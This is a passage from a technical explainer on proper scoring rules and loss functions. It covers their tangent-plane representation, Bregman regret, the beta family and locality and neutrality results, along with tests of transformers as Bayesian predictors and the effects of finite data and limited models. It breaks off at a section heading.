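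Aswadi and colleagues give an example with infinitely many coins. For each sequence, a computer draws a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and generates ones and zeros with that probability. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the frequency of ones is 5/32, or 0.156, but the best prediction for the probability that the next digit is a one is (5 + 1)/(32 + 2), or 0.176. The uniform prior pulls the prediction slightly towards one half.

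The prior here is the mix of tasks in the training data. If the drawer instead held nine 80% coins and one 20% coin, the correct probability of heads after one tail would be 0.615, but a model trained on the two-coin drawer would predict 0.32. That model applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior is right only for the drawer it was trained on. Changing the mix of tasks therefore causes the same problem as rebalancing classes.

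Some developers exploit this by training on purely simulated data. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, study prior-data fitted networks, which are trained on many small datasets drawn from a chosen prior. The network reads each dataset with a new input and predicts the new label, with NLL as the loss. After training, it can make predictions from a real dataset without further fitting. When the label is a real number, these networks usually divide an interval into bins and output a probability for each. Kang and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when each bin gets its share of the posterior predictive distribution, after cutting off whatever falls outside the interval. The binned distribution only approximates a smooth one, but the approximation improves as the bins get narrower.

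They also show that a transformer can compute the answer for Gaussian process regression, a standard family of smooth-curve problems. A transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and its attention layers combine information from different positions in the input. In their construction, each attention layer carries out one step of an iterative method for computing the mean and variance, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The final layers turn the mean and variance into bin probabilities. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In the networks they trained, the error also fell with more layers and finer bins. On house prices in Sacramento, a trained network's predictions closely matched those of a conventional Gaussian process, except in areas with no nearby sales.

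Training with squared error recovers the posterior mean. In *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the task is to estimate hidden rates from counts, much as an insurer might estimate each driver's accident rate from one year of accidents. The rates come from an unknown distribution. A transformer trains on simulated lists of counts, each generated from a different random distribution of rates, to minimize the squared error between its estimates and the rates used in the simulation. With unlimited simulated data and a network that can represent any function, its estimate of each rate is the average value of that rate given the whole list of counts.

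Cannella and colleagues prove that a simple, broad prior is enough for such an estimator to do well even when the real distribution of rates is unlike the simulated ones. As long as the rates stay below a known limit, the posterior concentrates near the actual distribution as the number of counts n grows, and the estimator's excess squared error over one that knows that distribution shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. Their transformer, trained on lists of 512 counts, beat a strong classical estimator on two kinds of test distribution.

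Lists longer than any in training are a practical example of inputs that never occur in training. Cannella and colleagues show that if an ideal estimator for lists of length n extends to longer lists in the way transformers of a certain type do, it treats each count as a fraction of an observation. If it were trained on lists of 512 and tested on lists of 2,048, it would give each count a quarter of its proper weight, so the evidence would still add up to 512 observations. The error stays low but stops improving in proportion to the data. Kang and colleagues found a sharper dependence on architecture. Networks whose attention layers normalise their weights remained stable on datasets larger than those in training, while networks without this step failed, although both used the same loss.

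### Tests against known answers

For a made-up task, we can calculate the exact posterior predictive distribution and compare a trained network's predictions with it. We can't do this for real text because nobody knows the distribution.

The first round of such tests, in December 2025, used small transformers with about 2.7 million parameters. In one task, the network saw examples from a random one-to-one mapping between symbols. Each example rules out one output for the remaining inputs, so the exact forecast spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs. Every training sequence used a new mapping, and there were far too many possible mappings to memorise. On 2,000 new mappings, the entropy of the transformer's forecasts differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. In a second task, the network had to track a hidden state that changed at random and could be observed only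 through noisy symbols. The error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length, 20 steps, and rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

Feed-forward networks of the same size, without attention layers, failed on both tasks even though they received the entire sequence as input. Their errors were 1.85 bits on the mappings and about 0.4 on the hidden states. The data and the loss were the same, so the same function minimized the loss for both kinds of network, but only the transformers got close to it.

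The precision depends heavily on the training setup. In a separate comparison of architectures, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, about 650 times the figure above. Two other published figures for this task are inconsistent. One is a mean KL divergence of 0.00011 from the exact answer, and the other is a mean total variation (the largest error in the probability of any event) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small allows a total variation of at most about 0.007, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or must measure something else.

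Comparing entropies also misses some errors. The forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy, so a network that confused them would show no error by this measure. The follow-up paper *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) therefore also compares the probabilities that the network implicitly assigns to competing explanations of the data.

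In the first task, a sequence shows how a mapping acts on the numbers 0 to 15. With probability one half, the mapping is a rotation, which adds the same constant to every number and wraps round after 15. Otherwise it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Any first example fits some rotation, so it provides no evidence for either kind. If the second example fits the same rotation, the odds in favour of a rotation become 15 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping would produce that output, out of the 15 remaining, only one time in 15. A third matching example multiplies the odds by 14. The posterior probability of a rotation goes from 0.5 to 0.938 to 0.995, and after the third example the entropy of the next prediction is 0.056 bits. If all mappings were arbitrary, it would be 3.7 bits.

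A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols that changed their meaning in every sequence, and began each sequence with a header giving their order. Renaming the numbers doesn't change the exact answer, because the header contains everything needed to work out the rotation. The network failed, with an entropy error of 1.28 bits. A network 112 times as large also failed. When the symbols kept the same meaning across sequences, the error was 0.009 bits.

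Changing symbols weren't an obstacle in themselves. Another task used mappings that pair up the symbols, so if A goes to B, B goes to A. A network can spot this pattern by matching symbols, without arithmetic, and it came within 0.01 bits of the exact answer with both numbers and changing symbols. The difficulty seems to be reading the order from the header and then doing arithmetic with it. A network trained only to read the header got 100% right, while one that had to do both steps got 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

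Dalal and colleagues also gave these tasks to large commercial language models. The models shifted towards the simpler explanation as evidence accumulated, as Bayes' rule requires, but their probabilities were about 55 times further from the exact values than those of the small specialised network. The comparison is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens for some models and drew few samples from others.

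Aswadi and colleagues try to recover the whole posterior over the hidden task. They let a trained transformer continue a prompt many times. Each continuation, if long enough, gives a value of the hidden quantity, such as the share of ones in the sequence. The distribution of these values across continuations shows the posterior that the transformer's predictions imply. For the uniform coins, this posterior closely matched the exact one after the prompt with 5 ones.

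Their linear regression results are harder to interpret. Before training, they drew eight sets of coefficients from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used one of the eight. The loss is therefore lowest for a network whose posterior covers only those eight sets. On prompts from the eight tasks, the recovered posterior matched this one. On prompts from other tasks, it matched neither this posterior nor the one that would be correct if the coefficients could take any value. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network departs from both posteriors on such prompts or whether their method fails there. Neither would be surprising, because such prompts almost never occur in training, so bad predictions on them add almost nothing to the expected loss.

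With few training tasks, the networks behaved as if only those tasks existed. With many, they behaved as if the coefficients could take any value, although considering only the training tasks still gives the lowest expected loss. With 32 tasks, the network first came close to the general solution for any coefficients, then moved towards the one specific to the training tasks, as the theorem implies it should if training goes on long enough and the network is large enough.

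## The general form of strictly proper losses

NLL and the Brier score needed separate proofs, but a single construction produces both of them and every other strictly proper loss. It derives the loss from the tangents of a concave curve.

### A loss as a set of tangents

With two classes, squared error is (v − y)², where v is the forecast probability and y is the outcome, 0 or 1. If v equals the true probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p). This is the entropy H(p), the lowest expected loss possible for each p. Its graph is an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at p = 1.

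If the forecast stays at 0.8 while p varies, the penalty is 0.04 for an ill patient and 0.64 for a healthy one, so the expected penalty is 0.04p + 0.64(1 − p), a straight line in p. At p = 0.8 the line and the arch have the same height, 0.16, and the same slope, −0.6, so the line is the tangent to the arch at 0.8. At p = 0.9 the line is at 0.10 and the arch is at 0.09, which are the average squared errors for outputs of 0.8 and 0.9 in the file of 100 patients.

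The line's heights at its two ends, 0.64 at p = 0 and 0.04 at p = 1, are the two penalties for a forecast of 0.8. The tangent at any other forecast gives its penalties in the same way, so we can recover the whole scoring rule from the arch.

### The representation theorem

With more classes, the curve becomes a surface over all distributions q, and the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Let h be the list of slopes of H at q, one for each class. The penalty when class j occurs is

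S(q, j) = H(q) + h·(e_j − q)

Here e_j is the one-hot label of class j. The formula starts at height H(q) and follows the tangent plane to the corner that represents certainty about class j. Averaging over outcomes replaces e_j with its mean, p:

S(q, p) = H(q) + h·(p − q)

Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, give the theorem in this averaged form, which makes the proof short. If H is strictly concave, each tangent plane touches it at one point and lies above it everywhere else, so the expected loss S(q, p) is greater than H(p) whenever q ≠ p. Forecasting p itself gives an expected loss of H(p), so S is strictly proper. If H is concave but has straight stretches, some tangent planes touch it at several points, and S is proper but not strictly proper.

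Conversely, let S be any proper rule and define H(p) = S(p, p). For a fixed forecast q, the expected loss is the sum of the penalties S(q, j) weighted by p(j), so it is linear in p. Because S is proper, H(p) is the minimum of these linear functions at p, and a minimum of linear functions is always concave. The function for q equals H at q and is never below it, so it is a tangent plane to H at q, with slopes S(q, j). When we substitute these slopes into the formula, H(q) cancels and leaves the original rule. If S is strictly proper, each of these planes touches H at only one point, so H is strictly concave.

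Gneiting and Raftery name the theorem after McCarthy and Savage and give a rigorous version of it. Savage had described his own version as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery assume that penalties are finite, except that a forecast may incur an infinite penalty for a class to which it gave probability 0. If H has a corner at q, it has several tangents there, and any of them can be used. Gneiting and Raftery score forecasts by rewards, so their curves are convex and the tangents lie below the curves. Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem for penalties, as here.

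### From entropy to loss

Shannon entropy is H(q) = −Σ q(k) ln q(k), and its slope for class k is −ln q(k) − 1. The −1 has no effect, because the entries of e_j − q add up to 0, so we can use h(k) = −ln q(k). Then h·q = H(q), and

S(q, j) = H(q) − ln q(j) − H(q) = −ln q(j)

For the Brier score, start with H(q) = 1 − Σ q(k)², whose slopes are −2q(k):

S(q, j) = 1 − Σ q(k)² − 2q(j) + 2Σ q(k)² = 1 − 2q(j) + Σ q(k)²

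This is the expanded form of the squared distance between e_j and q.

Other surfaces give other rules. The table shows four of them applied to the winter day, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Entropy H(q) | Penalty S(q, j) | Expected loss of q | Expected loss of p | Regret of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −Σ q(k) ln q(k) | −ln q(j) | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.085 |
| 1 − Σ q(k)² | squared distance from e_j to q | 0.520 | 0.460 | 0.060 |
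| −√(Σ q(k)²) | −q(j)/√(Σ q(k)²) | −0.698 | −0.735 | 0.037 |
| 1 − largest q(k) | 0 if the top class occurs, otherwise 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

The third row is the spherical score, which comes from psychology and is also strictly proper. The fourth is accuracy, whose surface consists of flat pieces, one for each class that can be the most probable, so every forecast that favours dry weather has the same tangent plane.

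The linear penalty 1 − q(j) fails for a different reason. With two classes, its lowest expected loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p, the same as for accuracy. But at p = 0.9, the line for a forecast of 0.9 has height 0.18 and the curve has height 0.1, so the line doesn't touch the curve there.

### Regret as the gap below the tangent

The regret of q is its expected loss minus H(p), which is the height of the tangent plane at p minus the height of the surface:

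regret = H(q) + h·(p − q) − H(p)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, after Lev Bregman, who introduced it in 1967. With Shannon entropy, it is the KL divergence, and Gibbs' inequality is the fact that the gap is never negative. With 1 − Σ q(k)², it is

Σ p(k)² − Σ q(k)² − 2Σ q(k)(p(k) − q(k)) = Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

This is the squared distance from the Brier decomposition. Every strictly proper loss therefore splits in the same way, into an entropy that no forecast can reduce and a regret that is zero only when the forecast equals the true distribution.

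For small errors, the gap below a smooth curve is about half the curvature times the square of the error. All smooth strictly proper rules with nonzero curvature therefore behave like a weighted squared error when the forecast is nearly right. (Waghmare and Ziegel give a factor of one quarter instead of one half, but this would halve the regret that they themselves state for the quadratic score.)

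Many measures of distance between distributions are not the regret of any scoring rule. With two classes, suppose the regret were |p − q|. Then |p − q| + H(p) would have to be a straight line in p for every forecast q. But |p − q| has a corner at p = q, so H would need an opposite corner at every point, which is impossible for a concave function. Waghmare and Ziegel report that among divergences that average a function of the ratio of the two probabilities, as total variation does, only the KL divergence corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

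### Two classes and the weight function

With two classes, the theorem gives the penalties for an output v as

S(v, 1) = H(v) + (1 − v)H′(v)

S(v, 0) = H(v) − vH′(v)

where H′ is the slope of H. Let w(v) = −H″(v), the rate at which that slope falls. Differentiating the penalties gives −(1 − v)w(v) for label 1 and v w(v) for label 0. If the true probability is p, the slope of the expected loss is

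−p(1 − v)w(v) + (1 − p)v w(v) = w(v)(v − p)

If w is positive, the expected loss falls until v reaches p and rises after that, so we can choose any positive weight function w and integrate to get a strictly proper loss. For (v − y)² the weight is 2 everywhere. For NLL it is 1/(v(1 − v)), which is 4 at v = 0.5 and about 101 at v = 0.01.

The weight function also explains why the penalties for the two labels in Norton's power rules must match, since both must have the same weight. A penalty of v⁴ for label 0 has slope 4v³, so w(v) = 4v², but a penalty of (1 − v)⁴ for label 1 requires w(v) = 4(1 − v)². These weights differ, so the two penalties do not form a proper loss.

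### Weights as the costs of decisions

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, interpret the weights in terms of practical decisions. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose forecast probability of illness is above a threshold c. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and leaving an ill one untreated incurs a loss of 1 − c. For a patient with probability p of being ill, the expected loss is (1 − p)c with treatment and p(1 − c) without it. Treatment has the lower expected loss exactly when p > c, so c is the right threshold for these losses. A threshold of 0.2 suits a disease for which missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

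Now suppose that people use the same forecast v for many decisions with different thresholds, and let w(c) be the importance of threshold c. If the patient is ill, the forecast causes a mistake at every threshold above v, each with loss 1 − c. The total loss is the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from v to 1. With w(c) = 2 it is (1 − v)², and with w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) it is the integral of 1/c, which is −ln v. If the patient is healthy, the mistakes occur at thresholds below v, each with loss c, and the totals are v² and −ln(1 − v). Squared error therefore weights all thresholds equally, while NLL puts great weight on thresholds close to 0 or 1.

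Regret has the same interpretation. If the true probability is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.8, the forecast leads to a wrong decision only at thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9. The extra expected cost at threshold c is 0.9 − c. Integrating this over those thresholds gives 0.01 with the Brier weights and 0.037 with the NLL weights, which are the gaps in expected loss between outputs of 0.8 and 0.9 in the patients' table.

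Two strictly proper losses can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. If an illness has probability 0.10, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.25 have regrets of 0.0081 and 0.0225 under squared error, so 0.01 is better. Under NLL the regrets are 0.144 and 0.072, so 0.25 is better, because NLL gives so much weight to thresholds between 0.01 and 0.10. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data does not remove such disagreements. But if both forecasts are on the same side of the true probability, every strictly proper two-class loss gives the closer one the lower expected loss.

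Gneiting and Raftery also prove a version of the converse, which Schervish published in 1989. Under mild continuity conditions, every proper two-class rule is a weighted total of threshold losses, though the weight may be concentrated at single points. The rule is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight. Accuracy is not strictly proper because all its weight is at one half.

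Decision problems with more classes and actions also generate proper rules. The penalty for a forecast is the loss from the action that has the lowest expected loss under that forecast. When outcomes follow p, no action has a lower expected loss than the best action for p, so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than p. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, define the generalised entropy of a decision problem as its lowest expected loss, which is Shannon entropy when the loss is logarithmic. With only a few actions, many forecasts lead to the same choice, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

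### The beta family

Buja and colleagues arrange the common two-class losses in one family, with weights

w(v) = v^(a−1) (1 − v)^(b−1)

These are the formulas of the beta distributions, except that a and b may be zero or slightly negative. The table shows the cases with a = b and omits multipliers and added constants.

| a = b | Penalty for output v when the label is 1 | Weight at 0.01 divided by weight at 0.5 |
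|---|---|---|
| −½ (boosting) | √((1 − v)/v) | 127 |
| 0 (NLL) | −ln v | 25 |
| ½ | arcsin √(1 − v) − √(v(1 − v)) | 5 |
| 1 (squared error) | (1 − v)² | 1 |
| 2 | (1 − v)³/3 − (1 − v)⁴/4 | 0.04 |
| Towards infinity (accuracy) | 1 if v is below ½, 0 if above | 0 |

Boosting combines many crude classifiers into a good one. Its output F can be any real number, and its penalty is e^(−F) for label 1 and e^F for label 0. The expected penalty is lowest when F is half the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Converting F to a probability with this relation gives the loss in the first row, which is strictly proper. This loss depends even more on extreme probabilities than NLL does, and Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite it.

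When a and b differ, the loss treats the two labels differently. With a = 1 and b = 3, the penalty is proportional to (1 − v)⁴ for label 1 and to v⁴ − (8/3)v³ + 2v² for label 0. The average threshold under these weights is a/(a + b), or 0.25, which suits decisions where a missed case is three times as bad as a false alarm. If a and b grow in the same proportion, the weight concentrates around that threshold.

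### Losses that recover a mean

Losses other than squared error also recover the mean of a numerical target. Miller and colleagues identify all the differentiable losses that do this when the target y can be any number from 0 to 1. They require the expected loss to be lowest at the mean, and only there, whatever the distribution of y. A loss meets this requirement exactly when its slope with respect to the output v is w(v)(v − y) for some positive function w, the same weight function as before.

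The proof uses targets with only two values, y₁ and y₂. We write the slope of the loss as G(y, v)(v − y) and set v to the mean. The probability-weighted distances from v to the two values are then equal, so the expected slope can be zero only if G(y₁, v) = G(y₂, v). Since this is true for every pair of values on either side of v, G depends only on v.

Miller and colleagues add a symmetry condition, that exchanging the labels 0 and 1 makes no difference, which means w(v) = w(1 − v). They describe squared error and NLL as two of the simplest losses that meet both conditions, but every row of the beta table with a finite value of a also meets them. Requiring the loss to depend only on the difference between output and target leaves just squared error, because the slope w(v)(v − y) can then depend only on v − y, so w must be constant. This is Savage's result for intervals.

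Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, remove the restriction to the range from 0 to 1. Take a function φ that bends upwards everywhere, and define the loss for a target t and output a as the gap between φ and its tangent at a:

D(t, a) = φ(t) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(t − a)

If the target T has mean m, averaging and rearranging gives

E D(T, a) = E D(T, m) + D(m, a)

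The last term is zero only at a = m, so every such Bregman loss recovers the mean. For φ(t) = t², this is the squared-error decomposition. For φ(t) = −ln t and positive targets, the loss is t/a − ln(t/a) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of target to output. The mean is still the best output even though this loss is asymmetric. Predicting 1 when the target is 2 gives a loss of 0.307, while predicting 2 when the target is 1 gives 0.193.

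Banerjee and colleagues also prove the converse. If the mean is the unique best output for every distribution of the target, the loss must be a Bregman loss, provided it is smooth enough and equals zero when the output matches the target. The scoring rules for classes are Bregman losses up to a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. With φ = −H and the one-hot label e_j as the target, D(e_j, q) equals S(q, j) minus that term.

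### The only local rule

Among all these losses, NLL is the only one that looks at nothing but the probability of the class that occurred, provided there are at least three classes. To prove this, suppose the penalty is s_j(q(j)), where each s_j is a differentiable function. By Lagrange's method, an honest forecast can have the lowest expected loss only if

p(1) s₁′(p(1)) = p(2) s₂′(p(2)) = p(3) s₃′(p(3)) = …

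If we hold p(1) fixed and move probability between the second and third classes, the first expression doesn't change, so p(2) s₂′(p(2)) stays constant as p(2) varies. Since p(1) can be as small as we like, this covers every value of p(2) between 0 and 1. The same argument works for each class, and the constant is the same for all of them. If we call it −a, then s_j′(t) = −a/t, so s_j(t) = −a ln t + b_j, with a > 0 if the rule is strictly proper.

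With two classes, the argument fails because fixing one probability fixes the other. The penalty (1 − q(j))² is then half the Brier score, so it is strictly proper. With three classes, the same penalty is improper. On the winter day, its expected value is lowest at (7/9, 2/9, 0), where the forecast probability of snow is 0 although the true probability is 0.1.

Bernardo proved the corresponding result for densities in 1979, under regularity conditions. He thought that a scientist's conclusion should be judged only by the probability it gives to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses. If the penalty can also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the observed value, other strictly proper rules exist. One example is the Hyvärinen score, which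 doesn't change when the density is multiplied by a constant, so researchers can use it to fit models whose normalizing constant is too hard to compute.

### The only neutral and symmetric rule

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, chose different requirements. He wanted a rule for comparing theories that predict probabilities in experiments, and he asked for four properties:

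- The order in which we list the classes makes no difference.
- Adding a class that has probability 0 in the forecast, and does not occur, leaves the score unchanged.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The regret stays the same when the truth and the forecast change places. Selten calls this neutrality.

Only the Brier score, with any positive multiplier and any added constant, satisfies all four conditions. NLL isn't neutral, because the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Dividing the Brier score by the number of classes violates the second condition. For example, adding hail to the list with probability 0 lowers the score of q on a dry day from 0.38/3 to 0.38/4.

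Neutrality and strict propriety single out squared error only when there are two classes. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, if the slopes of H vary continuously with the forecast, the regret is symmetric exactly when the rule is equivalent to a squared distance between class codes. The two-entry codes for dry weather, rain and snow give such a rule, but it treats dry weather differently from the other two classes, so it fails Selten's first condition.

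Neutrality makes sense for comparing two theories when either could be true. It is harder to justify for a trained model, because the data always come from p. No strictly proper rule for three or more classes can be both neutral and local. Suppose the weather is dry after forecasts of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). NLL is local, so it gives both forecasts a penalty of 0.693, while the Brier score gives them 0.38 and 0.50.

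## Limited models and finite data

The proofs show which forecast has the lowest expected loss. To conclude that a trained network outputs that forecast, we need three more conditions. The average loss on the training data must match the expected loss, which generally requires infinitely many examples. The network must be able to represent the true conditional distribution, and training must reach the minimum. Real training runs meet none of these conditions exactly, and each failure changes the outputs in a different way. Miller and colleagues give the first two, finite data and limited models, as the reasons trained estimates differ from the true probabilities.

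### Training frequencies

If the network can represent any function and training on finite data reaches the minimum loss, its output for each input is the frequency of each label among the training examples with that input. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that these frequencies are reliable as probabilities if the data represent the real task.

Even in representative data, label frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance, and we can calculate the effect on the Brier score exactly. Let f be the list of label frequencies among D independent examples with the same input. The variance of f(k) is p(k)(1 − p(k))/D. These variances sum to H/D over the classes, where H = 1 − Σ p(k)² is the lowest expected Brier score. The expected score of f is therefore H + H/D on new examples. On the examples that produced f, its average score is 1 − Σ f(k)², which has an expected value of H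 − H/D. The table shows both expected scores for the winter day, where H is 0.46.

| Examples per input | Expected score on the same examples | Expected score on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.414 | 0.506 |
| 100 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| 1,000 | 0.4595 | 0.4605 |

The true distribution has an expected score of 0.46 in both columns. The frequencies score better than the true distribution on the data they came from and worse by the same amount on new data.

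The first row describes memorisation. If an input occurs once, its label frequencies are the one-hot label, so the output that minimises training loss assigns probability 1 to the label that occurred. The training loss is then 0, the minimum under both the Brier score and NLL. Most inputs occur only once. For example, two medical records rarely share the same age, weight, blood pressure and test results.

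Suppose a network has memorised its training patients and gives each new patient the label of the most similar one. If both patients have a 0.9 probability of illness, their labels differ 18% of the time. The expected squared error on new patients is then 0.18, twice the lowest possible value of 0.09. The expected NLL is infinite, or about 1.24 if we keep the outputs between 0.001 and 0.999. Predicting the true probability gives an expected NLL of 0.325.

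For NLL, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calculates that predicting the observed frequencies from D examples with K classes gives an expected excess loss of about (K − 1)/(2D), which is 0.005 for the hundred patients. The formula is an approximation for large D. Strictly, the expected excess is infinite, because there is a chance of about 1 in 38,000 that all hundred patients are ill, and the frequencies would then give health a probability of 0.

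The formula also shows why a language model can't work by counting. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, all realistic continuations, the same context would have to occur about 1.6 million times to bring the excess down to 0.01. Most contexts occur once, so the model has to apply what it learns from one context to similar ones.

### Held-out data, regularisation and large datasets

A low training loss can come from learning the true probabilities or from memorising the labels. Developers therefore set some examples aside and compute the loss on those. If the held-out examples played no part in training, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss, as in the last column of the table. The theorem applies to this expected loss, so a model that is certain of memorised labels can no longer score better than one that predicts the true probabilities.

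Many developers stop training when the held-out loss stops falling. If they compare hundreds of models on the same held-out examples and keep the best one, its loss on those examples will again look slightly too low, because it did best partly by luck.

Regularisation means any change to training that discourages an exact fit. The simplest example is to pretend that we have seen one extra example of each class. After one ill patient, the output is then 2/3 instead of 1. If the true probability of illness is 0.9, adding these examples lowers the expected squared error on new patients from 0.18 to 0.171 and the expected NLL from infinity to 0.53. It also biases the outputs towards one half, but the bias fades as real examples accumulate. Neural networks more often use a penalty on large weights, which discourages sharp differences between the outputs for similar inputs.

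Label smoothing changes the target directly. It has the same effect as replacing each label with a uniformly random class with probability ε, so the best forecast becomes (1 − ε)p(k) + ε/K, where K is the number of classes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) extends label smoothing from NLL to every proper score. The smoothed scores are still strictly proper for the smoothed target, but they differ in how heavily they penalize departures from it.

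With 100 classes, a certain outcome and ε = 0.1, the best forecast gives the true class a probability of 0.901. A model that ignores the smoothing and gives the true class a probability of 1 gets an infinite penalty under NLL. Its Brier score, written as a reward, is 0.8020 instead of 0.8119, and its spherical score is 0.9010 instead of 0.9011. These differences are so small that the models sometimes ignored the smoothing in practice, so Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for classes whose probability falls below the smoothed minimum.

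More data gives more accurate frequencies for inputs that recur. With enough data, a network with a fixed number of weights also can't store every label, so it has to rely on regularities that hold across examples. When a language model reads each text only once, its loss on each new batch, measured before it trains on that batch, is a loss on unseen text.

Duplicates make this test unreliable. If a scraper accidentally collects one essay a thousand times, the essay is more frequent in the dataset than in the source, and the model learns to reproduce it.

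### Models that cannot represent the truth

If the data are unlimited but the model family is too simple to output p(·|x) for every x, training finds the member of the family with the smallest average regret, because regret is the only part of the expected loss that depends on the model.

Miller and colleagues prove this for every loss that recovers the mean, extending a result that White proved for squared error. They illustrate it with six training points at three distinct inputs. A curve can pass through the average label at each input, but a straight line can't. For any such loss, the line that best fits the six points also best fits the three averages. This isn't true for the fourth-power loss.

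The losses measure closeness differently, so the choice of loss now affects the answer. Suppose that coughs and rashes are equally common, that the true probabilities of illness are 0.5 for a cough and 0.01 for a rash, and that the model must output exactly twice as high a probability for a cough as for a rash. Squared error is lowest when the outputs are 0.404 for a cough and 0.202 for a rash, and NLL is lowest when they are 0.366 and 0.183. The NLL model is closer on the rash, where the true probability is near 0, and further off on the cough. The choice doesn't matter if a model must give the same output for every input, because all strictly proper two-class losses then lead to the overall frequency, as with the 0.62 for the whole clinic.

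### Ranking reversals

Two losses can also rank finished forecasts in opposite orders, as with the illness that had a probability of 0.10. Suppose a rarer event has a probability of 0.01, and one model predicts 0.0001 while another predicts 0.05.

| Forecast | Regret under squared error, two-class form | Regret under NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |

When the true probability is 0.01, a forecast of 0.0001 is better under squared error than a forecast of 0.05, with about 16 times less excess error. Squared error depends on the difference between forecast and truth, which is about 0.01 for the first forecast and 0.04 for the second. Under NLL, the forecast of 0.05 is better because NLL is much more sensitive to ratios, and 0.0001 is too low by a factor of 100, while 0.05 is too high by a factor of 5.

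The better loss depends on how the forecast will be used. If the true probability is 0.01, an insurer who relied on a forecast of 0.0001 would charge a hundredth of the fair premium and go bankrupt. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do the same thing at 0.0001 as at 0.01, but might do something different at 0.05.

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, compared 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016 with the weather that followed. The average squared error was a respectable 0.0676, but the average NLL was infinite because it rained several times after a forecast of zero chance of rain. The national weather service confirmed that it typically judged these forecasts by squared error and a threshold loss, neither of which penalizes a forecast of zero especially heavily when it rains.

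Painsky and Wornell then fitted a simple curve to data from January, using NLL, and used it to convert each official forecast into a new one. On the April data, the new forecasts had an NLL of 0.234 and a squared error of 0.0675. Removing the zeros cost almost nothing by the service's own measures. (The threshold loss rose from 0.0898 to 0.0901.)

### Low NLL regret guarantees low Brier regret

The two losses can disagree about rankings, but the Brier regret, summed over classes, is never larger than the KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small Brier regret.

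To prove it, let δ be the total amount by which the forecast underestimates the classes it underestimates. Both distributions add up to 1, so the forecast overestimates the other classes by the same total. The absolute differences therefore add up to 2δ, and Pinsker's inequality gives

KL divergence ≥ ½(2δ)² = 2δ²

The Brier regret is the sum of the squared differences. For non-negative numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so the underestimated classes contribute at most δ² and the overestimated ones at most δ². Together,

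Σ (p(k) − q(k))² ≤ 2δ² ≤ KL divergence

On the winter day δ is 0.2, and the three quantities are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.085.

There is no reverse bound on KL divergence in terms of Brier regret, because a forecast that assigns probability 0 to a possible class has finite Brier regret but infinite KL divergence.

Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound for a whole class of two-class losses. The losses must be smooth and strictly proper, and the penalty for each label must be a convex function of the forecast probability. The weight functions explain why. The penalty for label 1 has slope −(1 − v)w(v), and if the penalty is convex this slope rises with v, so (1 − v)w(v) falls. In the same way, v w(v) rises. Both equal w(½)/2 at v = ½, so w(v) is at most w(½)/(2v) below one half and at most w(½)/(2(1 − v)) above it. In either case it is at most w(½)/2 times 1/(v(1 − v)), the weight function of NLL.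 Regret is built up from these weights, so the regret under any such loss is at most w(½)/2 times the KL divergence. (For squared error, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound twice as tight.)

This is a good argument for NLL when nobody knows how people will use the forecasts. A model with a small NLL regret has a small regret under every loss in the class, while a model with a small Brier regret may have an enormous NLL regret. But when the model is limited, training on the Brier score can give a better Brier score than training on NLL, as in the example of the two symptoms.

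The class excludes the boosting loss, which isn't convex in the forecast probability. The boosting loss's weight also grows faster than that of NLL as the forecast approaches 0 or 1, so no multiple of the KL divergence bounds its regret.

### Training that stops early

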